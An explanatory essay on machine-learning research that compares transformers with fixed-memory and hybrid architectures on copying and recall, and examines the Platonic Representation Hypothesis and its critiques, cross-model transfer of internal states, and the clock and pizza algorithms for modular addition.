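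Jelassi and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can use this to copy. Suppose it has to copy CATCOW and has written CATC so far. The last letter, C, occurs twice in the original, followed by A the first time and O the second, so matching on one letter is ambiguous. The last two letters, TC, occur only once, and the letter after them is O. The first layer can therefore label each position with the few letters before it, and the second can find the position whose label matches what the model has just written. Copying can fail only if a sequence of the chosen length repeats. For 300 random letters and matches of five letters, the chance of a repeat is below 300² / 26⁵, or about 0.8%. However, the stored keys and values take up more space as the text gets longer.

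Trained networks showed the same difference. In models of about 160 million weights, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory model to learn to copy strings of up to 300 tokens. In a test where all the models had learned to copy strings of up to 50 tokens perfectly, the fixed-memory models' accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded that length, while the best transformer stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 tokens.

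The most useful comparison of models with similar loss used two existing families of language models trained on the same data, Pythia transformers and Mamba models. The Mamba models had slightly lower losses. Jelassi and colleagues gave each model an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million weights, did better than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion. Someone choosing between them by loss would have picked the worse model for this task.

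Fixed-memory models can sometimes do better than transformers. If the model is told which item to look for before it reads the list, it needs to remember very little. In that case, the fixed-memory models did as well as the best transformer and better than the other transformers. Jelassi and colleagues also cite work in which LSTMs tracked a changing value over long sequences on which transformers failed.

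### How the average hides the gap

Predicting ordinary text also requires looking up earlier passages. If a text says that "Hakuna Matata" means "no worries", a model can use that passage to complete the phrase when it next occurs. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, call this associative recall. They trained 17 models and compared attention with gated convolutions, which use less compute and combine tokens at distances set by their weights. Attention can find a match at any distance because it compares contents, but a filter set in advance has to cover every distance at which the match might occur. They prove that gated-convolution networks must get wider to handle longer inputs, while attention models don't have to.

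They then separated the tokens that a model could predict by recalling a rare pair of tokens from earlier in the text. These were 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and the gated convolutions. For example, an attention model with 360 million weights had an average loss of 2.25, and Hyena, one of the gated-convolution models, had 2.31. On the recall tokens, their losses were 0.69 and 1.34, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50% and 26% for the right token. An attention model with 70 million weights did better on these tokens than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

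This is a milder form of the problem of rare inputs. Most of the difference in average loss came from weak recall, but the average alone made gated convolutions look slightly worse overall. They had even scored perfectly on earlier recall tests, but those tests used a small vocabulary and required recalling only one item at a fixed position, whereas predicting real text may require several lookups at varying distances.

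### What hybrid models do about it

Arora and colleagues found that adding a little attention to a convolutional model closed up to 97.4% of the gap. Many recent language models follow this approach on a larger scale, with a few full attention layers among many layers that need less compute. Those other layers often use linear attention, which adds each key and value into a running table. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that linear attention is formally a recurrent network. If the keys have d entries, its memory holds d² + d numbers, however long the text is. With d = 128, that is 16,512 numbers.

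*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives a fairly controlled comparison between an existing transformer, Olmo 3, and a closely similar model with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The hybrid learned more from each training token and scored 14.1% better on a test of long-document abilities. This is consistent with the copying results because the recurrent layers replaced attention layers that covered only a limited window of recent text, and the hybrid kept some full attention for looking up distant text.

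*Physics of Language Models* (2026) concludes that linear layers suit stored knowledge and very short contexts, while models need attention to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that disabling attention in a small hybrid Qwen model increased perplexity (e to the power of the loss) from 7.6 to 625, while disabling linear attention increased it to 268,337. The model therefore relies mostly on its linear layers for ordinary prediction, although it was trained with both types and neither was meant to work alone.

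Linear and full attention layers don't divide the work cleanly. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the linear layers construct the query that full attention uses for the lookup. Concentrating recall in a few layers may also make it fragile. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning can break long-range recall.

### Equal loss within one architecture

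Even models of the same architecture can reach the same loss but differ in ability. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using artificial languages whose rules they knew so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained transformers almost to that limit, then trained a simple classifier on each network's representations to recover a sentence's hidden grammatical structure.

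On one such language the lowest possible loss was 3.196. A normally trained transformer reached 3.204, and the classifier got 89.9% on one task and 49.2% on a harder one. A second transformer, deliberately trained to do badly on such tasks, reached 3.206, but the classifier got only 83.1% and 42.3%. An imaginary "lookup table" that represents each sentence only by the correct probabilities had the lowest possible loss but scored just 71.2% and 39.7%. Larger models and models trained for longer also scored higher on the tasks after the loss had stopped improving.

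Liu and colleagues explain this by flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They prove that, under certain conditions, the randomness in small-batch gradient descent keeps moving a network towards flatter solutions after it has reached the lowest loss. In their experiments, networks with flatter solutions had more useful representations.

This evidence shows that the loss doesn't determine what else a network can do, but the most extreme examples were a sabotaged network and a hypothetical one. Ordinary training consistently favoured the better solutions, as the case for convergence predicts. Real language models are also much further from their lowest possible loss. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared models trained on real text that differ in how they choose a few of many subnetworks to process each token. The model with the best perplexity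 did worst on two of three tests, but all the models were so small that they scored near chance, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

### What does a new seed change?

The evidence so far mostly concerns pretraining, where every run learns to predict a fixed body of text. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the random seed makes little difference to the loss, roughly 0.02. But developers then put models through post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning. In this method, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Patel and Han note that many of the gains of the last two years have come from reinforcement learning.

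An OpenAI employee who posts on X as "roon" reportedly said that repeating this stage with a new seed and the same dataset gives a model a slightly different personality. The company reportedly tries to limit this drift but finds it hard. This anecdote came without measurements, and outsiders cannot repeat the training to check it.

Separate training runs could plausibly develop different behaviours that earn the same reward. Suppose a model greets people formally half the time and casually half the time, the grader scores both equally, and each rewarded greeting makes its own style a little more likely. If one run happens to produce more casual greetings early on, it will reinforce that style and produce still more of them, while another run can drift towards formality. Many training methods subtract the average reward, which weakens this feedback but still leaves some random drift. Betker's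 claim that the dataset determines behaviour is less persuasive here, because each run generates part of its own data.

More computation wouldn't obviously remove such differences, since the reward favours neither style. To measure them, a developer would have to repeat post-training with several seeds and compare the resulting models on the same conversations. Similar losses or benchmark scores would not show whether the models differ in style.

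### Which differences would more scale remove?

For inputs of a fixed size, theory gives some reason to expect differences between architectures to shrink as networks grow. In *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) prove that a large enough network of almost any architecture without feedback can approximate any continuous function of such inputs, provided it includes at least one operation more complicated than multiplying by constants and adding. This fits the close match between convolutional networks and transformers on images, though architectures can still differ in how large they must be and how easily they train.

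Copying is different because the text can grow while the memory stays the same size. More training data or weights cannot make a fixed-size memory hold more than its limit. A larger memory only moves the limit to longer texts.

In practice, though, models are often far from that limit. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, so a million tokens need about 16 million bits, or roughly 490,000 32-bit numbers. Thirty linear-attention tables of the size described above could hold them in principle. Jelassi and colleagues also point out that the large Mamba models had enough memory for passages they failed to copy. Most observed failures therefore seem to come from what each architecture learns easily by gradient descent, and better training methods might reduce them. *Physics of Language Models* argues that longer training alone is unlikely to be enough, because linear layers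 learn long-range recall much more slowly than attention does. It predicts that hybrids will need some attention until that changes.

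## Do different networks come to represent the world in the same way?

Networks with different architectures may have similar abilities but still represent information differently. Their representations are hard to compare directly, because one network may produce 768 numbers for an input and another 4,096, with no one-to-one match between them. Researchers therefore give both networks the same set of inputs and compare which inputs each one represents as similar. They call agreement between the networks "alignment", which is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.

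### Two ways to measure similarity

The first step is to record each network's activity for the same n inputs and subtract the average activity from each pattern. For every pair of inputs i and j, we then multiply the two patterns entry by entry and add up the results. This inner product is large when the patterns point in the same direction. One network gives a table K of such numbers and the other gives a table L. Both have n rows and n columns, however many neurons the networks have. Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the tables:

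CKA(K, L) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Reordering the neurons, rotating all the patterns together or multiplying them by a constant does not change the score. The two XOR networks give identical outputs on their four training inputs, but the CKA of their hidden activity on those inputs is only 0.04.

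The other common measure uses nearest neighbours. Suppose the two words closest to "cat" are "dog" and "wolf" in one model, and "dog" and "lion" in another. The models share one neighbour out of two, so the overlap for "cat" is 1/2. Averaging this overlap over all inputs gives the mutual nearest-neighbour score. With k neighbours and n inputs, two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average. This score depends only on which inputs are closest to each other, while CKA also depends on how the models relate dissimilar inputs.

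### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they have different architectures and objectives or learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing it are like two shadows of the same scene. On this view, a network that models either photographs or sentences well enough must capture some of the structure of the scenes they depict.

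They suggest three causes. The first is the number of tasks, because each additional task rules out some representations. The second is capacity, since a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. The third is the simplicity bias discussed earlier, which they expect to grow stronger as networks get larger.

They also describe an idealized world in which convergence would be exact. A "contrastive" network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. At its best solution, the inner product for observations a and b equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

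ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If a and b each have a probability of 10% and occur together with a probability of 2%, this is ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.69. If they occurred together only by chance, it would be zero. Suppose every event has exactly one image and one description. Two images then occur together as often as their descriptions do, so a network trained on images and a network trained on text end up with the same table of inner products. Real images and texts don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not convey what it is like to watch a solar eclipse.

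Their first experiment compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, by looking at which ten photographs each model placed nearest to each one. Models that solved more of 19 other image tasks were more similar to each other than the weaker models were. However, 49 of the 78 were small networks that each learned from a different collection of images, some of them synthetic, so the weaker models may have differed partly because their training data did.

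The second experiment used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. Huh and colleagues gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether the neighbours of an image matched the neighbours of its caption. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely. The highest score was about 0.16, which means that an image and its caption shared 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference.

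"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" uses a neighbour measure, chosen after CKA had shown only a very weak trend. The reason given is that the exact similarity between, say, an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. That is sensible, but the evidence then supports a narrower claim than the hypothesis makes.

### How much of the similarity comes from the measurement?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why larger models can score higher without being more alike. The first is width. With d neurons and n inputs, the CKA of two unrelated networks is roughly proportional to d/n while that ratio is small. When d is much larger than n, random patterns for different inputs are nearly perpendicular. Both networks' similarity tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike even if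 the networks are unrelated. In some comparisons on the 1,024 Wikipedia images, d was eight times n.

The other reason is that deeper models have more layers to compare. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

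Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that the images no longer go with their own captions, and repeating the whole calculation many times. They take as a threshold τ the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. A real score s then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

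Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with vision models on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, even for close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on shared local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since two networks with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse doesn't hold.

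Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, but they may not be very similar to the input. If the collection contains only a few cars, those cars may be a sports car's neighbours in both models because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose for a vision model and captions that mention the same make for a language model. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by searching for neighbours in a much larger collection. The score for one vision model and one language model was 0.135 with 1,024 candidates and 0.008 with 15 million. When they instead counted the nearest 1% in every collection, the score stayed stable.

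Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so a harder test alone does not explain the fall. Images and text seem to produce similar broad categories but different details within them.

Captions leave out much of what is in a picture, so better descriptions might close the gap between language and vision models. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. They also compared how models ranked the distances between images of the same category, such as different pictures of one breed of dog. Six language models agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The language models had thus learned consistent details from the captions, but vision models arranged the same details differently.

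It is less clear whether alignment between vision and language is still growing. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend when ability was measured with reasoning tests, though the trend partly continued for tests closer to text prediction. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Both groups found that a vision model and a language model remain much less alike than two models trained on the same kind of data.

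So the evidence for convergence is weakest for the most ambitious part of the hypothesis, which compares images with text. There is better evidence that two language models represent text similarly, though this still depends on which texts are compared. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that an alignment score reflects the inputs as well as the models, and that we shouldn't expect much alignment on inputs far from the training data. High scores on ordinary text are therefore poor evidence of alignment on unusual text.

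### Do better networks agree more?

Huh and colleagues summarize their vision results by saying that strong models are all alike, while weak models differ from one another. If this held generally, alignment would rise with accuracy. Umar and Laio (2026) tested this in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* by training identical networks on separate samples from the same source.

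In their simplest case, the right output is a weighted sum of d input numbers plus random noise, and the network has two layers without the nonlinear step σ. S is the ratio of signal to noise, and α is the number of training examples divided by d. They derive the correlation ρ between what two such networks learn:

ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) for α above 1

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) for α below 1

With S = 5, the correlation is 0.36 when there are half as many examples as inputs, zero when the numbers are equal, and 0.83 when there are twice as many examples. More data can therefore make networks less alike before it makes them more alike. With equal numbers of examples and inputs, the network has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, including the noise, so its solution mostly reflects the noise, which differs between samples.

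The error on new inputs is also highest at that point, so alignment and accuracy are partly related. But Umar and Laio show that with more examples than inputs, a stronger signal makes two networks more alike without reducing their error. The same error is smaller relative to a stronger signal, so a fairer comparison keeps the signal strength fixed. With S = 5, the standard formula for such networks gives an error of 0.7 times the variance of the signal at α = 0.5, and 1.0 times that variance at α = 1.2. The correlation is 0.36 at α = 0.5 and 0.5 at α = 1.2, so the less accurate networks are more alike.

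Umar and Laio saw the same dip in alignment in small ReLU networks and in image classifiers, where they added noise by replacing some labels with random ones. In another comparison, a linear network predicted better than a ReLU network, but the ReLU network's representations contained more information about the linear network's than vice versa. These networks are tiny compared with language models, so the results don't refute the trend that Huh and colleagues observed, but they show that we can't infer good performance from alignment, or alignment from good performance, without knowing something about the data.

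In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) question whether there is a single best representation for networks to converge on. "Umwelt" is a biological term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet but not red, which suits them for finding flowers. They argue that a bee with a larger brain and more experience would still not have human representations. In their view, networks become similar only to the extent that they share constraints such as training data, objective and architecture.

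The two hypotheses make different predictions about how networks will still differ. If the remaining differences are errors on the way to one ideal, they should vary haphazardly between networks and shrink as networks improve. If they come from constraints, as the Umwelt hypothesis holds, networks with the same constraints should differ from the rest in the same way. Language models agree with each other on details that vision models arrange differently, which fits the Umwelt hypothesis better. However, that hypothesis is easy to fit to almost any result, because one can usually find a shared constraint to explain a similarity after the fact. It would be more convincing if researchers specified the constraints in advance and predicted which networks would match.

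### What do vision models share?

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke the representations of 162 vision models into parts to find out what the models have in common, which a single score for two networks can't show. They gave each model 22,248 photographs of objects and calculated how similarly it represented each pair. They then described each model's table of similarities with 50 "dimensions", each of which assigns every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might give high weights to animals and another to red things. Finally, they matched each model's dimensions with those of every other model and measured how often each dimension recurred.

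Corrected for chance, the scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave a score of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from identical across models. Most models had a mixture of widely shared and unusual dimensions. People who looked at the photographs with the highest weights said that 80% of the most widely shared dimensions at least partly concerned a kind of object or concept. They could make no sense of 78% of the least shared dimensions.

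This supports the Platonic hypothesis in one respect, since the models agreed most on categories that people also recognize. Differences in architecture, objective and training data did not explain which dimensions became universal. Model size and performance did not explain it either, although the hypothesis predicts that larger and better models should have more in common. The unusual dimensions mattered as much as the shared ones for reconstructing a model's similarities, so we can't dismiss them as minor noise, though the result doesn't show how much they affect what a model does.

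Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, explains how such differences can escape notice. Many similarity measures give most weight to the directions in which activity varies most, so a small shared core can coexist with many dimensions specific to each model. For example, suppose two networks share one dimension with a variance of 10, and each has 50 unrelated dimensions of its own with a variance of 1. Their CKA is

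10² / (10² + 50 × 1²) = 0.67

This looks like substantial agreement, but five sixths of the variance in each network is its own.

### A theorem, and what it assumes

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) proves the hypothesis mathematically for one family of networks, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns from pairs of inputs, such as two captions of the same photograph. One term of its loss falls as the representations of the two inputs become more similar, and a second term prevents the network from giving every input the same representation.

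They prove that, in a world with a finite number of states, a JEPA trained on images and one trained on text learn the same representation up to a rotation. The theorem assumes that every image or text fully determines the state it comes from, and that any two states are paired as often in the image data as in the text data. It also assumes that both networks reach the lowest possible loss, and that only one representation does so, up to a rotation. Because each input comes from exactly one state, we can rewrite both losses as functions of the states. These functions are identical, so they have the same solution.

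Most of the difficulty lies in the assumption that there is only one solution. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, shows that it fails if both inputs in a pair always come from the same state, except when the representation is large enough to capture every difference between states. Suppose there are three equally likely states, cat, dog and car, and a network represents each by one number. Here are two possible networks:

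| State | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| Dog | −1.22 | 0.71 |
| Car | 0 | −1.41 |

Each network gives the same number to every picture of a cat, and likewise for dogs and cars. Each network's numbers also average 0 and have a variance of 1, as the second term of the loss requires. So both networks have the lowest possible loss, but one gives cats and dogs opposite numbers and the other gives them the same number. Rotating a single number can only change its sign, and that doesn't turn either network's numbers into the other's.

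The theorem avoids this problem if some pairs link different but related states, for example by pairing cats with dogs more often than with cars. Its formal statement allows such pairs, although the paper's introduction describes each pair as two observations of one scene. Li also points out that real captions omit much of the picture, so the theorem does not cover the experiments. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge this and prove a limit on how far two representations can differ when their pairs do not quite match.

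Their experiments are interesting even without the theorem. They trained one text network on pairs of texts about the same image and another to predict the next token, as is usual. On the nearest-neighbour test with Wikipedia images, the first network scored 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, while the second needed 900 million samples of the same data to score 0.111. A JEPA with 109 million weights reached 0.184, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion.

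Balestriero and LeCun suggest that next-token prediction is less efficient because it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation. The two parts share wording and style as well as subject, and no image network can match the wording. The experiments therefore support convergence, but also show that the training objective strongly affects how fast it happens and perhaps how far it goes. A score of 0.184 is still low, and it comes from a small collection of data. Koepke and colleagues found that on this collection the test mostly measures broad categories.

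### Can one language model use another's representations?

Similarity scores don't show whether one network could use another's activity. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on factual recall by moving a single internal state from one language model to another. They gave the first model the text "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally continue with "Berlin". They took a second model's state at the word "France", converted it, and used it to replace the first model's state at "Germany". The transfer worked if the first model then answered "Paris".

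They call such a state a "key", because later layers use it to look up a fact stored in the model's weights. The conversion is a Procrustes map, which finds the rotation that best fits one set of points to another. Let z be a donor state, μ_A the donor's average state and μ_B the recipient's. The converted state is

μ_B + sR(z − μ_A)

R is a rotation (or reflection) and s is a single number that adjusts the overall size. We can calculate both without gradient descent. We first subtract the average state from each set of states and put the results in two tables, Z_A and Z_B, where matching columns hold the states for the same fact. We then multiply Z_B by the transpose of Z_A and use singular value decomposition to split the product into UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths. The rotation is R = UVᵀ, and s is the overall size of Z_B divided by that of Z_A.

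A small example may help. Suppose that, after we subtract the averages, three countries have these states:

| Country | Donor | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| France | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Germany | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| Japan | (−2, −2) | (1, −1) |

Rotating every donor state a quarter turn anticlockwise and halving its length gives the recipient's corresponding state. If the donor represents Italy as (2, 2), this map predicts that the recipient represents it as (−1, 1), even though we didn't use Italy to find the rotation. Real states have thousands of dimensions, and a map between them fits less perfectly.

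Cheng and colleagues tried 20 pairs drawn from 12 base models (models that have not gone through post-training), with 1.5 to 27 billion weights. They started with 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors, and for each pair used only those that both models could recall. They fitted the map on some subjects, chose the layers using others, and tested on a third group.

The recipient gave the donor's answer in a median of 41% of cases. Inserting the recipient's own state for "France" worked only 55% of the time. That is a reasonable upper limit, and the converted state reached about three quarters of it. Controls such as random rotations never exceeded 2.2%. More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation. A small trained network beat it significantly in one pair of models and did worse in 11.

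The rotations could also be chained. Converting a state from model A to B and then to C kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of converting it directly from A to C. A rotation that used only 256 combined directions per model kept 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. Donor states also made recipients answer correctly on 18% of what the researchers call "dark memories", facts that a model has stored but fails to recall by itself.

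This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the recipient's later layers actually used the transferred state. A rotation cannot stretch some directions more than others, so its success suggests that the models arrange these subjects in much the same way overall, rather than only sharing a few neighbours. This doesn't conflict with the results of Gröger and colleagues, who compared language models with vision models. However, the experiment tolerates many small differences, because the transferred state only has to be close enough to the recipient's own state for "France" to retrieve "Paris".

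### Are laboratories training copies of the same AI?

Two days after *Plato's Key* appeared, Trask (2026) drew a much larger conclusion in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*. He argues that if a simple rotation lets one model use another's activity, networks must be converging on the same neurons, and laboratories are "spending billions of dollars to create copies of the ~same AI". He suggests that 99.99% of training may produce neurons that already exist, and that developers could transplant these and train only the rest. He also expects AI progress to level off once models run out of new concepts to gather.

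A shared geometry does not imply shared neurons. If two networks had the same neurons, reordering those neurons would be enough to match the networks, but a rotation usually mixes neurons. For example, rotating the activity pattern (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), so activity in one neuron becomes activity in two. *Plato's Key* shows that the models' states are related in a simple way, but the individual neurons could still be quite different. The 99.99% figure doesn't come from the experiment either.

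A bigger problem is that the experiment tests only facts that both models know. If two models each know 1,000 facts, it could give the same result whether they have 300 or 900 in common. It was designed to test whether models represent shared knowledge in compatible ways, and it cannot measure how much of their knowledge they share.

The transfer also moved less than Trask's plan would require. The donor supplied a representation of France, but "Paris" came from the recipient's own weights. If the recipient had never learned the capital of France, the donor's representation could not have retrieved it. Even the "dark memories" were facts that the recipient had already stored. The experiment does not show that a developer could copy one model's knowledge into another and skip most of the training.

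Factual recall also leaves out most of what people mean by "the same AI". The experiment did not test whether the models write the same code, make the same mistakes in a long argument or respond similarly to a dangerous request. It also used base models, whereas commercial chatbots have gone through post-training. Models with similar representations may still use them differently, as the XOR example with changed outgoing weights showed. According to *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026), it is still unknown whether models that arrive at similar representations get there by similar steps.

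Trask's prediction of a plateau has a further weakness. Language models learn from overlapping text, so we would expect them to acquire many of the same concepts even if the world contained far more. Their agreement is therefore little evidence of what they could learn from new experiments or other kinds of data.

A more modest version of his argument is plausible. Developers probably use a lot of computing power teaching new models the same common facts, and compatible representations might help them reuse some of that work or apply what they learn about one model to another. To support the stronger version, researchers would have to transfer abilities to models that lack them and compare finished models on questions where they disagree.

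## Do networks with the same behaviour use the same algorithm?

Two networks can represent their inputs similarly and still do different things with them, so we also need to compare their mechanisms. Researchers have done this most thoroughly in small networks that learn modular addition. The task is to add two whole numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. A clock face does this with p = 12, since 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on the task with p = 59. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible questions, so two networks that answer them all correctly can differ only in their internal steps or in how strongly they favour the right answer.

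### Two ways to add on a clock face

Both solutions that Zhong and colleagues describe begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The network represents a by the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number that emerges during training. On an ordinary clock face, k is 1 and each hour is 30 degrees.

The "clock" solution adds the two angles, using the standard formulas

cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

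sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then compares the resulting point with the point for each possible answer c, by multiplying their coordinates and adding. This gives c the score

cos(w(a+b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a+b)) · sin wc = cos(w(a+b−c))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

The "pizza" solution takes the midpoint of the two points instead. Its coordinates are

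(cos wa + cos wb)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

(sin wa + sin wb)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza. The position along the line depends on a − b. The line's angle is only half of w(a+b), so the network still has to double it. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. Applied to the midpoint's two coordinates, this trick gives roughly |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b)). Turning the axes by 45 degrees and repeating it gives the matching sine. The score for c is then approximately

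|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The table shows its effect on an ordinary clock face.

| Sum | Correct answer | Clock: score of correct answer | Clock: next best | Pizza: score of correct answer | Pizza: next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
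| 8 + 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The pizza solution fails completely on 8 + 2 because the two numbers lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is also the centre, but the answer is different. With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles. A clock network with three circles had an accuracy of 100%.

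### What decides which solution training finds?

The clock solution has to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, which attention can do. The pizza solution needs only absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). Zhong and colleagues therefore varied the strength of attention from zero, where the layer treats every position equally, to the normal setting. The networks mostly learned the pizza solution below a threshold strength and the clock solution above it. The threshold rose as the networks became wider. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the ordinary layers more capable but helps attention less.

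An architectural choice therefore changed the mechanism without changing the accuracy, which was perfect in all the networks Zhong and colleagues compared. Some networks also learned solutions other than the clock and the pizza. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

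### One algorithm or several?

Chughtai and colleagues studied a wider family of tasks called group operations. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. The researchers describe a general method in which the network assigns a matrix to each operation, multiplies the matrices of the two inputs, and compares the product with every possible answer. If the operations are rotations of a circle, this method reduces to the clock solution.

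Chughtai and colleagues found the method in networks with different architectures and for several groups. However, the random seed affected which families of matrices a network used, how many it used, and the order in which it learned them. In modular addition, choosing families of matrices corresponds to choosing circles. With p = 59 there are 29 distinct circles, so a network that uses three of them has 3,654 possible choices. They conclude that their results support weak but not strong universality.

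Stander and colleagues soon challenged even the weak version. They analysed networks trained on the same card-rearranging task under identical conditions and concluded that the networks used a different method. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile such findings by describing the networks more abstractly. They based their description on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13, it must be 10.

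The circles provide vaguer clues of the same kind. One circle in Zhong's pizza network had k = 17, so each number sits 17 fifty-ninths of a turn beyond the previous one. The number 7 lands right next to 0, because 7 × 17 = 119, and two full turns are 118 fifty-ninths. An answer wrong by 7 therefore gets a clock score of 0.99 on this circle, almost as high as the correct answer's. But it scores only −0.62 and 0.19 on the network's other two main circles, with k = 3 and k = 44. Its total is 0.56, while the correct answer's is 3. Several answers are plausible on each circle, but only the correct one is plausible on all of them.

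McCracken and colleagues argue that clock and pizza networks both follow this plan and differ only in how they carry it out. They also prove that the number of circles needed for one answer to score clearly higher than the rest grows only with the logarithm of p, and their counts in trained networks closely match this result.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza solutions are the same algorithm. They examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the clock and the pizza network, the inputs to each group of neurons after attention formed a flat disc, as expected for the pizza solution. They conclude that the clock solution, as originally described, does not arise in practice. However, Zhong and colleagues had measured how much the correct answer's score depends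 on a − b, using a scale on which 1 means no dependence. Their clock network got 0.85 and their pizza network 0.17. Even if both networks form a disc in one layer, they must differ in some other way to produce such different results.

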